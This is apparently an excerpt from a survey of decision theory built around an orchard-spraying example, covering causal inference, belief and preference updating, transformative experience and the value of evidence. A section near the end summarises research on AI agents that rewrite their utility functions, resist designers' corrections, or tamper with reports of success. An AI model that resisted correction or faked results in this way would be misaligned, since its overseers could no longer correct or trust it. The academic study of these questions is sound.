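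In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) disagrees with Dawid, who hopes to express causal assumptions as statements about probabilities under different conditions. Pearl argues that correlations alone can't establish the effects of interventions, so some causal information has to come from a person who knows the subject. An entomologist, for example, may know that the pest arrives before anyone sprays. Pearl thinks people store such knowledge as a picture of which things respond to which, and that it need not come from experiments, since we can say that the moon causes the tides without imagining that someone moves the moon.

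Dawid agrees that assumptions like these need a good argument behind them. He and Pearl mainly disagree about the best language for stating them. Papineau (2025) proposes a metaphysical theory of causation to explain why anyone can draw causal conclusions from non-experimental data. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, ask what could justify a decision maker in treating an action as an intervention, and look for the answer in assumptions of symmetry.

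### The evidentialist's reply

An evidential decision theorist can avoid the misleading totals. If the grower has found the pest, that is part of the grower's evidence, so the relevant survival rates are 60% and 20%. The news values are then 50 for spraying and 20 for not spraying, the same as the causal expected utilities.

If the grower hasn't inspected the trees, the news value of spraying depends on how likely the orchard is to be infested given that this grower sprays. Other owners' decisions were evidence of pests because those owners had presumably seen some. A grower who hasn't looked has no reason to treat the decision as evidence either way, so the probability of infestation is 0.5 for both acts. Spraying then has a news value of 65 and not spraying has 55, so the evidentialist sprays too.

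Sometimes the agent's own choice seems to be a symptom. Vassend discusses the familiar example of a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, where smoking itself is harmless. Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that an agent with the gene would notice a craving, or "tickle", for a cigarette. Once the agent has taken the craving into account, smoking provides no further evidence about the gene. Similarly, a grower who feels an unexplained urge to spray might treat the urge as some evidence of pests, in which case spraying would provide no further evidence of them.

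Vassend describes such replies as ways of conditioning on confounders, though evidentialists often don't describe them that way. He thinks they fail in some cases, including the case of the mechanism that is best left alone. He also argues that if both sides can justify their probabilities in any way they like, the theories no longer differ. An evidentialist could answer that beliefs about what pests do are ordinary beliefs, which anyone may use. The dispute doesn't affect the grower's choice here, because both theories recommend spraying, and both need the same records and much the same background knowledge to do so.

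### Acts without precedent

Suppose a company offers the grower a new compound that nobody has used on an orchard. It also costs 10. The grower is 50% confident that it would kill the pest, in which case an infested crop would do as well as a clean one. Otherwise the compound would have no effect. If the orchard is infested, a sprayed crop would survive with probability 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55. The grower thinks there is a 50% chance that the orchard is infested, so the overall probability of survival is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.725. Using the compound is worth 62.5, and leaving the trees alone is still worth 55.

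Dawid gives the general version of this calculation under the heading of a "no-data decision problem". The agent doesn't know which distribution of results an act would have, so it assigns credences to the possible distributions and averages over them:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(θ) · P(y | θ, do(a))

Here θ stands for whatever the agent is unsure of, such as whether the compound works. If the grower's credence that it works is above 2/7, or about 29%, that is enough to justify the cost. But a separate 10% chance that the compound would destroy the crop would reduce the value of using it to 55.25, and the grower would have almost no reason to try it.

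The grower's 50% may come from the observed results of other acts. Perhaps the compound killed the pest in a laboratory dish, or about half the compounds in the same chemical family have worked in the field. This reasoning by analogy loosely assumes exchangeability, since the grower treats the new compound as one more member of the family. The grower might also rely on an agronomist whose earlier advice turned out well. The combination is new, but the grower can predict its result from beliefs about the parts.

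People often make such predictions by imagining what would happen, as Timothy Williamson explains in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). He describes someone who sees a rock slide into a bush and wonders where it would have gone if the bush hadn't been there. The person pictures the rock bouncing down the slope and concludes that it would have ended up in a lake. Experience of slopes and falling objects shapes what people imagine, so someone seriously trying to answer this question won't picture the rock flying off into the sky, though they could.

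According to Williamson, experience can guide the imagination in this way without serving as evidence in the usual sense. The person needn't remember any particular rock or be able to state a law of motion. An experienced grower may likewise have a good sense of how a heavy, oily spray would affect young leaves without being able to cite a case. But imagination trained on familiar sprays may be a poor guide to one that works quite differently.

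Some agents can't put numbers on their predictions. In another of Vassend's cases, a person with no technical skill has a computer that sometimes freezes, and knows only that tinkering with it would probably make it worse. This is enough to show that the person should leave it alone, even if they have no idea how likely the computer is to freeze.

### The outcome nobody observes

The grower can't learn from checking the crop what a different choice would have led to. In the framework that the statistician Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s, each orchard has two potential outcomes, one for each act, and the effect of spraying on that orchard is the difference between them. But the grower can observe only the outcome of the act he or she performs. In 1986 Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

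Studying more orchards doesn't remove the problem, because we see only one potential outcome for each. Among the infested orchards, 60% of crops survive if sprayed and 20% if not. At least two accounts of what spraying does to individual crops fit these rates exactly.

| | Survives only if sprayed | Survives either way | Lost either way | Survives only if unsprayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spraying never ruins a crop | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
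| Spraying ruins some crops | 60% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

The first three columns are the dependency hypotheses K1, K2 and K3, and the last is one that the grower had previously ignored. Spraying is worth 50 and not spraying is worth 20 on both accounts, so the grower doesn't have to decide between them to use Lewis's formula, even though it uses a credence in each hypothesis.

Dawid argues that this is true of decisions in general. To choose an act, an agent needs to know how likely the various results would be under each available act. It doesn't need to know how the results of different acts are related in an individual case. Dawid (2000) had already described counterfactual arguments as "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for working out the effects of acts. He regards Holland's problem as a product of Rubin's framework, which splits a single outcome into two.

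Dawid's position is compatible with causal decision theory, though it can sound like a rejection of it. Before acting, the grower asks what would happen if the orchard were sprayed and what would happen if it weren't. Dawid calls these questions hypothetical because neither contradicts anything the grower knows. He reserves "counterfactual" for questions about what would have happened if the agent had done something else. Defenders of causal decision theory often use "counterfactual" for both kinds of question.

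Dawid's argument assumes that the agent cares only about what actually happens. But a grower might feel terrible about ruining a crop that would otherwise have survived, and count this as a further loss of 200. Spraying is still worth 50 if it never ruins a crop, but if it ruins 20% of them, it is worth only 10, which is less than the 20 for doing nothing. This grower needs to know which account is true, and survival rates can't show which one is.

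Dawid accepts that counterfactuals matter when we ask what caused a past event, as a court might if a neighbour blamed the spray for a dead tree. Pearl objects that Dawid's approach leaves no way to address such questions or to personalise decisions. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) defends the traditional statistical approach to choosing a patient's treatment and calls recent proposals by Pearl and others to use counterfactuals instead "dangerously misguided".

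### What competent agents must know

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved theorems that limit how well an agent can perform if it has no causal beliefs and only learns which acts work in which circumstances. Doing without causal beliefs might be appealing because they are hard to justify.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider agents that cope well with changes to their environment. In their example, a doctor who assesses patients' risks moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't learn by making random decisions about the new patients and watching the results. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must have a good idea of how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and symptoms are related.

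In the theorem, an agent observes part of its environment and makes one choice. Before it chooses, a local intervention may change a variable's value by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as "add 3" or "set it to zero". The intervention may also be a random mixture of such changes. The agent knows what kind of change has occurred. If it would choose optimally under every such mixture, its choices determine the whole causal graph of the variables that influence its utility, and their probabilities.

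If the agent's expected utility can fall up to δ short of the best possible, its choices determine an approximate causal model. The errors in the model's probabilities are zero when δ is zero and grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The model may also omit weak causal links.

The proof works by finding mixtures at which the best choice changes. In the orchard example, if a proportion *r* of orchards is infested, spraying gains 40*r* − 10 on average, so a competent grower will spray when *r* exceeds 25%. An observer who knows the grower's utilities, and knows that spraying makes no difference to clean orchards, can infer from this threshold that spraying raises the survival rate in infested orchards by 40 percentage points.

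The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent has to do well under all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables, and the best choice must not be the same in every environment. Even then, the theorem covers only "almost all" environments. In the exceptions, a variable might affect how widely another one varies but not its average, so it never affects expected utility.

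Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's choice does not affect the environment on which its utility depends. This is a serious restriction because it rules out cases like the orchard, where spraying affects whether the crop survives. The original theorem therefore shows that an agent must know how things in its environment affect one another, but not that it must know what its own acts would cause. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version for agents whose acts affect the environment, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

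Richens and Everitt also prove a converse. An agent with an accurate causal model of all the relevant variables can work out the best choice after any of these changes, for any utility function over those variables, without further data. This helps explain how someone can act sensibly in a new situation.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a later theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that there are at least two acts and that the probability of an act leading from one state to another never changes. A goal may consist of several sub-goals in order, and its depth is the number of sub-goals.

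Suppose the agent can handle every goal of depth *n* or less, in the sense that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If *n* is greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, and the error is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.75 when *n* = 2, which is practically useless, and about 0.07 when *n* = 101. These transition probabilities describe what would probably happen next under each act, so they are much like the distributions that Dawid says a decision requires.

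Richens and colleagues extract the estimates by giving the agent either-or goals, such as getting a certain result either at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times. A competent agent will aim for whichever is more likely, so an observer can narrow down the probability of the result by varying the cut-off. The researchers tested a simpler version of this method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 acts. With more training data, the agents could handle deeper goals and the recovered probabilities became more accurate, even though every agent violated the theorem's conditions by failing completely at some goals.

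The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses optimally, its policy places no useful limit on any transition probability. The best available act might succeed 99% or 1% of the time. Many standard examples in decision theory, including the orchard, involve a single choice, and a grower could make the right one with very inaccurate probabilities.

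Neither theorem requires the agent to have learned from the results of its own acts. Someone else could have supplied the information, or a designer could have built it in. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a predictive model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Their proof applies only to environments that the agent fully observes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses environments that the agent observes only partially.

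An agent can also meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem without knowing every causal relation in its environment. Suppose infested trees tend to have curled leaves. A grower may be able to predict how each available act will affect the pests and the leaves without knowing whether pests make leaves curl or curled leaves attract pests. But if a new disease began to curl leaves everywhere, the grower would need to know whether curled leaves attract pests to predict whether more pests would follow.

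## What learning changes and what it leaves fixed

New evidence may reach the grower after the first calculation and before any spraying. On the standard picture, it changes the credences in that calculation and nothing else. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a model agent with credences about the world and a utility function for its goals, whose credences evolve by conditionalization. An agent conditionalizes on E when it replaces each credence P(X) with P(X | E), the credence it already had in X on the supposition that E is true. After learning E, the agent values an act at

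U_E(A) = Σ P(K | E) · u(A & K)

The utilities u(A & K) are the same as before, and the agent still chooses the act with the highest total. (Whether it could ever have grounds to revise that rule is a separate matter.)

### A clean test result

Suppose the grower sends leaves to a laboratory to test for signs of any threat to the crop. A clean result is likely if nothing threatens the crop, as in K2, and unlikely otherwise.

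| | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before the test | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a clean result | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Credence after a clean result | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.39, which was the grower's credence that the result would be clean. Dividing each product by 0.39 gives the new credences, and the expected utilities become

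- U(spray) = 90 × 0.974 − 10 × 0.026 = 87.4
- U(do not spray) = 100 × 0.923 = 92.3

Before the test, spraying had an expected utility 30 higher than not spraying, but now the grower should not spray. The test left the utilities of the outcomes unchanged but lowered the grower's credence in K1 to about 0.05, below the 0.1 needed for spraying to be the better choice.

A bad result would have changed the credences to about 0.62, 0.07 and 0.31, making spraying worth 58.9 and not spraying 6.6. Since the better act depends on the result, the grower could reasonably have paid something for the test.

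Causal decision theorists conditionalize on test results as readily as anyone else, though not on the act they are evaluating.

### Why conditionalize?

Conditionalization is a substantive rule, and an agent could respond to evidence in other ways. Greaves and Wallace (2006) argue in *Justifying conditionalization* that conditionalizing maximizes expected epistemic utility, where epistemic utility measures how good it is to have certain credences given what is true.

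Suppose we measure the inaccuracy of a credence *c* in K1 by a penalty of (1 − *c*)² if K1 is true and *c*² if it is false. Before seeing the result, the grower can ask which credence would be best to adopt if the result is clean. Given a clean result, K1 has a probability of 0.051, so keeping the old credence of 0.4 has an expected penalty of about 0.170. Moving to 0.051 reduces this to 0.049, the lowest possible expected penalty.

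Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, considers a principle that Bas van Fraassen called Reflection. Roughly, your current credence in a claim, on the supposition that you will later have credence 0.9 in it, should be 0.9. Maher denies that rationality requires this. Suppose the grower, having seen the clean result, knows that dinner with a charming salesman would leave anyone 90% confident in K1, whatever the condition of their trees. The grower can foresee becoming this confident after such a dinner without treating that confidence as evidence for K1.

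But Maher argues that, under suitable conditions, it is irrational to bring about a change of credence that violates Reflection. After the dinner the grower would spray, and by the grower's present credences, spraying is worth 4.9 less than not spraying. Maher treats conditionalization as a special case of the principle against such changes.

### Outcomes, acts and news

The clean test result raised the expected utility of not spraying, which is an average over outcomes, from 40 to 92.3. It didn't change the utilities of the outcomes themselves, such as the 100 for an unsprayed crop that survives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard and Harper base both causal expected utility and news value on a single assessment of maximally specific outcomes. On the standard picture, learning doesn't change this assessment.

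Learning can greatly change the value of a piece of news. Suppose the grower has decided not to spray. Before the test, hearing that the crop will survive would raise the grower's expectations by 60, from 40 to 100. After the clean result, the same news would raise them by only 7.7. The grower might then react less to the news while caring about the crop as much as ever.

An outcome's utility stays fixed only if the outcome includes everything the agent cares about. Perhaps the 100 in the original table was an average, because the grower thought the crop equally likely to fetch 150 in a good market and 50 in a bad one. News of a bad market would then lower the figure to 50, even though the grower values money exactly as before, because the table left out the crop's price.

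The utilities represent the agent's present attitudes towards the possibilities being considered. *Conditional desirability* distinguishes these from the attitudes the agent would have after learning that a possibility was real. A grower who discovered that frost had ruined the crop might despair and no longer mind having wasted 10 on spray. The −10 in the K3 column represents how much the grower minds the waste now, when considering that possibility.

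### New information or new tastes

A neighbour who doesn't know about the test sees the grower cancel an order for spray and might conclude that the grower has come to dislike chemicals. People's values do change like this. Suppose a different grower, who has had no test, comes to care about some local bees. This grower counts harm to the bees as a loss of 190 and has long believed that spraying has an even chance of harming them. Every sprayed outcome is now worth 95 less on average, so the value of spraying falls from 70 to −25, while not spraying is still worth 40.

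Both growers have switched from spraying to not spraying. The neighbour could tell them apart by seeing what each does once certain that the crop needs the spray. The first grower will spray, because a saved crop is worth 90 and a lost one is worth nothing. The second will not, because spraying is now worth −5 even when the crop needs it.

Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, call a preference fundamental if none of the agent's other preferences grounds or justifies it. If you learn that the lottery ticket in someone's left hand is the winning one, you will start to prefer it to the ticket in the right hand. This new preference is derived from your desire for a winning ticket, which you had all along.

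Some economists have hoped to explain every change of preference in this way. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that fundamental tastes are stable and the same for everyone. On their account, a heroin user wants a commodity they call euphoria, and using heroin now makes euphoria harder to produce later. People who follow fashion always want social distinction, and only the clothes that provide it change.

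Such explanations sometimes work, but Strohmaier and Messerli object that heroin acts on the brain, so if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if the drug never altered a fundamental one. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), Richard Bradley adds that the beliefs one has to invent to keep tastes constant can be as ad hoc as an unexplained change of taste.

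Information can also alter fundamental preferences without giving a reason to alter them. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who loses all interest in parties after learning of a death from a letter. The letter causes the change, but nothing in it makes parties a worse means to something the person already wanted. They also describe two medical students who watch a patient die. Both already knew that patients die and roughly how it would feel, yet one switches to physics and the other stays. Strohmaier and Messerli explain the difference by saying that the students' preferences were equally strong but not equally robust. Neither student has learned a relevant fact on which to conditionalize.

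### Bradley's three models

Bradley's 2009 article compares three models that differ in what they allow to change. The classical conditioning model attributes every change of preference to new information and holds fundamental beliefs and desires fixed. It covers the clean test and the lottery ticket.

The Jeffrey conditioning model keeps fundamental desires fixed but also allows changes in the beliefs an agent brings to its evidence. Jeffrey devised this kind of updating for evidence that doesn't make anything certain. If the agent's new credences in a set of exclusive possibilities E_i are Q(E_i), its new credence in K is

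Q(K) = Σ P(K | E_i) · Q(E_i)

Suppose the laboratory phones with the result, but the line is bad and the grower is only 80% confident of having heard that it was clean. The new credence in K1 is 0.8 × 0.051 + 0.2 × 0.623, or about 0.17, which is still above 0.1, so the grower should spray. The grower should not spray only if they are more than about 91% confident that the result was clean.

This formula assumes that the conditional credences P(K | E_i) don't change. But the grower might reconsider them and decide that the laboratory would miss the fungus one time in five, not one time in twenty. A clean result would then leave a credence of 0.18 in K1, and spraying would again be the better act. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* argues that such changes in conditional belief can be basic, meaning that we can't always analyse them as the result of learning some further fact.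 If so, even a change that affects only beliefs need not be conditionalization.

Bradley's generalized conditioning model allows information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires all to change. It can represent the grower who starts to care about bees. The model works out how a change in the desirability of some propositions should spread to others. If W is the agent's new desirability function, Q its new credences and α_i the members of a partition, then

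W(β) = Σ Q(α_i | β) · W(α_i & β)

If the partition is "the spray harms the bees" and "the bees are unharmed", the desirability of spraying falls because one of its possible outcomes has become much worse. The model doesn't explain why the grower started to care about the bees. *The kinematics of belief and desire* presents preference change as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, rather than as something that follows mechanically from information and intrinsic desires.

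*Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) criticizes Bradley's Bayesian approach as unrealistic and compares it with a model by Sven Ove Hansson. In Hansson's model, an agent who has to change one preference should keep the ordering as close as possible to the old one. Both approaches concern how the rest of an agent's preferences should adjust once some have changed. Neither makes it irrational in itself to change one's fundamental preferences.

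### Updating utilities instead of credences

*Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?* raises a question that has some mathematical basis. Expected utility multiplies credences by utilities, so an agent could respond to evidence by changing its utilities and keeping its credences. For example, the grower could multiply every utility by the probability of a clean result under the relevant hypothesis.

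| | K1 (0.4) | K2 (0.4) | K3 (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | 4.5 | 81 | −0.5 |
| Do not spray | 0 | 90 | 0 |

With the old credences, spraying is now worth 34.1 and not spraying is worth 36. These are the earlier figures of 87.4 and 92.3 multiplied by 0.39, so the ranking is the same. The method works for any acts and any evidence because P(K) · P(E | K) equals P(E) · P(K | E). Michael Nielsen discusses this kind of updating in a 2022 article, where it is called "utility conditionalization".

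Someone who observed only the grower's choices couldn't tell whether the credences or the utilities had changed. But the new utilities don't measure how good the outcomes are. A sprayed crop that survives has a utility of 81 in the K2 column and 4.5 in the K1 column, though the grower has the same crop and the same bill in both. A grower who changed utilities instead of credences would also still say that K1 was 40% likely despite the clean result, and would receive the larger penalty for inaccuracy. The case for changing credences therefore depends on taking credences and utilities to be real attitudes rather than a convenient summary of choices.

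### Desire as belief

Evidence might change what an agent values more directly if desires depended on beliefs about what is good. Lewis considered the thesis that a rational agent desires a proposition A exactly as much as it believes that A is good. If Å is the proposition that A is good, and V measures desirability on a scale from 0 to 1, the thesis is

V(A) = P(Å)

Lewis argued that the thesis conflicts with conditionalization. He assumed invariance, which means that learning A doesn't change how desirable A is. If invariance holds, and the thesis holds both before and after the agent learns A, then P(Å) must equal P(Å | A), so whether A is good must be probabilistically independent of whether A is true.

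Learning can make independent propositions dependent. Let A be "the orchard goes organic" and Å "it would be good for the orchard to go organic", and suppose the grower has a credence of 0.5 in each and regards them as independent. The grower then learns that at least one of them is true. This rules out the case in which both are false, which had a probability of 1/4, so the credence in Å rises to 2/3. The two cases in which A is true remain equally likely, so P(Å | A) is still 1/2. According to the thesis, A would now be desirable to degree 2/3, but its desirability would drop to 1/2 once the grower learned A, which violates invariance.

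Bradley and Orri Stefánsson reject invariance in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015). In Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis was using, a tautology has a constant desirability, conventionally zero, because it is never news. As the agent becomes certain of A, the desirability of A must approach the tautology's. Jeffrey therefore held that nobody can desire what they already believe to be true, and Plato has Socrates say something similar in the *Symposium*.

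Their objection damages Lewis's argument but has little effect on the grower's choice. When the grower learns something, Jeffrey's convention moves the zero of the scale, which subtracts the same amount from the desirability of every proposition and so can't change which act ranks highest. Invariance is true if we hold the zero and the utilities of complete outcomes fixed, since learning A doesn't change how likely those outcomes are given A. Lewis could measure desirability this way, but he would have to let the value of the tautology vary.

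Bradley and Stefánsson don't defend the simple thesis either. They offer a separate counterexample to every version with only two levels of goodness. They defend the view that rational desires match expectations of goodness, where goodness comes in many degrees, provided that the content of a proposition like Å isn't fixed. A moral discovery could then change an agent's desires by changing what the agent expects to be good. They add that the value propositions could be about what would satisfy the agent's own considered desires rather than about objective morality.

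### Transformative experiences

L. A. Paul argues in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that agents sometimes can't supply the utilities that decision theory requires. An epistemically transformative experience teaches you what something is like, which you couldn't have learned any other way. In Pettigrew's example from *Transformative experience and decision theory*, you win toast with Vegemite if a coin lands heads and lose £1 if it lands tails. If you have never tasted Vegemite, you don't know how good the toast would be for you.

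Pettigrew's solution is to treat ignorance of your utilities as ignorance about the world. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the utility functions you might have, you include them in the states:

u(A & S & my utility function is u_i) = u_i(A & S)

Suppose losing £1 has a utility of −1, and you have a credence of 0.7 that the toast is worth 4 to you and 0.3 that it is worth −2. The toast is worth 2.2 on average, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, and you should take it. If you win and hate the toast, you learn which state you were in, but the utility of eating Vegemite as someone who hates it was already −2 when you took the bet.

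This keeps the standard picture but requires a common scale for the different utility functions. The £1 provides one here, assuming you would mind losing it equally in every case. For a choice like becoming a parent, it may be hard to find anything whose value to you would stay the same.

Paul objects that your credences about Vegemite or parenthood would have to come from other people's reports, and she thinks choosing on this basis is inauthentic. Pettigrew replies that you use those reports as evidence about yourself. If 70% of a large sample from your population place a high value on being parents, you might be 70% confident that you would too. But you would abandon that figure if you then learned that these people differed drastically from you in everything else they valued, whereas you would keep it if you were simply deferring to the majority.

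Personally transformative experiences, which change what you value, are harder to accommodate. Suppose you know that you now assign a value of 10 to not adopting a child and 6 to adopting one, but that if you adopted, you would come to assign 12 to adopting. Causal decision theory can treat your later values as effects of the act, so a dependency hypothesis can specify them, but this doesn't settle how much they should count.

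Pettigrew proposes a weighted sum of the utilities you assign at different times. If your present values get weight β and your later ones 1 − β, adopting is worth 6β + 12(1 − β). Not adopting is worth 10, since your values wouldn't change, so the formula favors adopting if β is less than 1/3. Pettigrew acknowledges that the formula leaves the choice of weights open. Giving little weight to future values that differ greatly from your present ones would let a left-wing voter disregard the right-wing values they may come to hold. The same policy would lead many people to reject parenthood just because they aren't parents yet.

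The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* instead makes the weight given to present and future values depend on the kind of value. In one example, you love Disney's water parks but will no longer love them in 20 years, when you would reach the top of the waiting list for a new one. It would be silly to pay £100 to join the list. In another, you expect to become hostile to immigration over the next 20 years, and you can choose now what your country's policy will be then. In that case you should follow your present values, because you regard the later ones as mistaken.

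The post explains the difference by dividing the utility of an outcome into parts. What you take to be objectively valuable counts only as you judge it now. The pleasure of an experience counts as you will judge it at the time. The value of living a life that contains, say, a long friendship counts as you judge it at every moment from now on. These rules give plausible answers, but only after you have decided which kind of value is involved. For example, a prospective parent may well be unsure whether caring more about family would be a new taste or a moral improvement.

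### Why an agent might keep its utilities

If an agent can choose whether its utilities change, it can evaluate that choice like any other. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses agents that can replace their own utility function. In its example, an artificial agent plays chess through a text interface, and its utility function assigns utility to winning. The agent discovers a bug that lets it submit a command replacing this function with one that assigns the maximum value of 1 to everything.

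Whether the agent should submit the command depends on how it calculates the value of the future. Suppose it plays one game per step, wins with probability 0.6 if it tries, and values each game at 0.9 times the one before. If it keeps trying, its wins are worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Suppose also that if it submits the command during the current game, it stops trying afterwards and loses every later game.

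| Value function | Utilities used to judge later games | Expected later play | Keep utilities | Replace them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have then | As planned now | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Those it has now | As planned now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Those it has now | As its later self would play | 6 | 0.6 |

A hedonistic agent replaces its utilities so that every game scores the maximum of 1, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Everitt and colleagues prove that this replacement is always optimal by the agent's own calculation, even if the agent correctly predicts how it would then play. They warn that in the worst case such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its new scores.

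An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utilities but overlooks the effect of the command on its later play, so it is indifferent to the command and might ruin itself by accident. A realistic agent predicts that the command would make its later self stop trying to win, and it judges the lost games by its present utilities. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the agent's original utilities. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting itself to run faster.

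The realistic calculation is the one that fits causal decision theory. The agent's later choices are among the consequences of its present act, so it should predict them correctly. The theory evaluates those consequences by the agent's present preferences. The agent keeps its utilities because an agent with different ones would do less to bring about what it now wants, so it doesn't need a special desire to remain the same.

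This result assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report victories that never happened, since this wouldn't change the utility function.

The same reasoning causes trouble if the original utilities were a mistake. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct those utilities. If the designers meant the agent's utility function to change as it learned more, the agent would want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observes that most values would lead an agent to prevent further changes to them, especially if it is supposed to acquire its values while it is already operating.

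Pettigrew's treatment of Vegemite suggests one way to avoid this. The agent can have a fixed utility function that refers to facts it doesn't yet know, such as what its designers really want. Finding out those facts is then ordinary learning, which the agent has no reason of this kind to resist. *Proper value learning through indifference* proposes compensating the agent instead. Whenever its utility function changes, the agent receives a constant amount of utility equal to the loss it expects from the change, measured by its current utility function. The realistic chess player would receive 6 − 0.6 = 5.4, making it indifferent between keeping its utilities and replacing them.

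An agent's present utilities can also give it good reason to change them. Suppose that, before the leaf test, a hypnotist offers to make the grower content with any harvest. A contented grower wouldn't bother to spray, so if the grower now cares only about money, accepting would reduce expected utility from 70 to 40. But if the grower also values contentment at 50, accepting would raise expected utility to 90.

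Other people may reward the change too. A neighbour who is a good judge of character might offer water worth 45, but only to someone who sincerely cares about the bees. A grower who came to care about them would stop spraying and expect 40 from the crop, for a total of 85 by the old utilities. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues doesn't cover this offer, because they assume that what an agent receives from its environment can't depend on how it has modified itself.

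## Whether to gather evidence before acting

The grower could have sprayed based on the original credences, without testing any leaves. Ordering the test is also an act, and the grower has to decide whether to order it before seeing the result. To evaluate this act, the grower can predict what each possible result would lead to and average over the results.

### What the leaf test is worth

There is a 0.39 probability that the test will come back clean. The grower would then leave the trees alone and expect 92.3. If the result is bad, which has a probability of 0.61, the grower would spray and expect 58.9. Choosing after the test is therefore worth

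0.39 × 92.3 + 0.61 × 58.9 = 71.9

Without the test, the grower's best option is to spray, which is worth 70, so the test is worth 1.9. The grower should pay for the test if the laboratory charges 1, but should spray without testing if it charges 3, even though the result might have changed the decision.

The test is worth so little because spraying is cheap. The grower would spray after a bad result anyway, so the test changes the decision only if the result is clean. There is a 0.37 probability that the result will be clean and the spray would have been wasted, in which case the test saves the grower 10. But there is a 0.02 probability that the result will be clean when K1 is true, in which case the grower loses a crop that spraying would have saved and is 90 worse off. The test is therefore worth 0.37 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 1.9.

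A perfect test would let the grower spray if K1 is true and save the money otherwise. The expected value of acting on its result would be 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 76. This is 6 more than the expected value of acting without a test, so no test of the trees could be worth more than 6 to this grower.

A test can be informative and still have no value to a decision. Suppose a cruder laboratory gives 30% of threatened orchards a clean result, instead of 5%. A clean result from this laboratory would lower the grower's credence in K1 from 0.40 to 0.22. But the grower should spray whenever that credence is above 0.1, so neither result would change the decision. The original test would also have no value if the grower expected to hear the result over a phone line so bad that they could never be more than 80% certain which result was reported.

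### Why free evidence can't be expected to hurt

If the test costs nothing, the grower can't expect to do worse by waiting for the result. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms takes his proof of this from a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. Savage had already proved a version in 1954, and Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched another in two unpublished manuscript pages from the 1920s.

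Splitting the value of each act between the two possible results shows how the proof works. Each entry below is the probability of a result multiplied by the act's expected utility after that result.

| | Clean result | Bad result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | 34.1 | 35.9 | 70 |
| Do not spray | 36 | 4 | 40 |

A grower who chooses now gets the total of whichever row they pick, while one who waits can pick the larger number in each column, which gives 36 + 35.9 = 71.9. The larger number in a column is never less than the number in any given row, so waiting can't give a lower total.

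In general, let E range over the possible results, and let max_A stand for the highest value that any available act A achieves. Then

- choosing now is worth max_A Σ_E Σ_K P(K) · P(E | K) · u(A & K)
- choosing after the result is worth Σ_E max_A Σ_K P(K) · P(E | K) · u(A & K).

The first line is the ordinary causal expected utility, because the probabilities P(E | K) add up to 1 for each K. The second line uses the fact that P(E) · P(K | E) equals P(K) · P(E | K). They differ only in whether the agent chooses one act for all the results or a separate act for each. If A* is the best act now, the best act after each result is at least as good as A* given that result, so the second sum is at least as large as the first. The sums are equal if one act would be best whatever the result, as with the crude laboratory, and otherwise the second is larger.

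Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize its citizens' total income after tax. Giving each state the tax regime that is best for its residents must produce at least as much total after-tax income as imposing one regime on all of them. They also stress that the theorem concerns expectations. A racing tip can still mislead you, just as a clean leaf test can mislead the grower.

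### What counts as free

The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof assumes. One assumption is that gathering evidence changes only the agent's beliefs. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it is already used up when he needs it.

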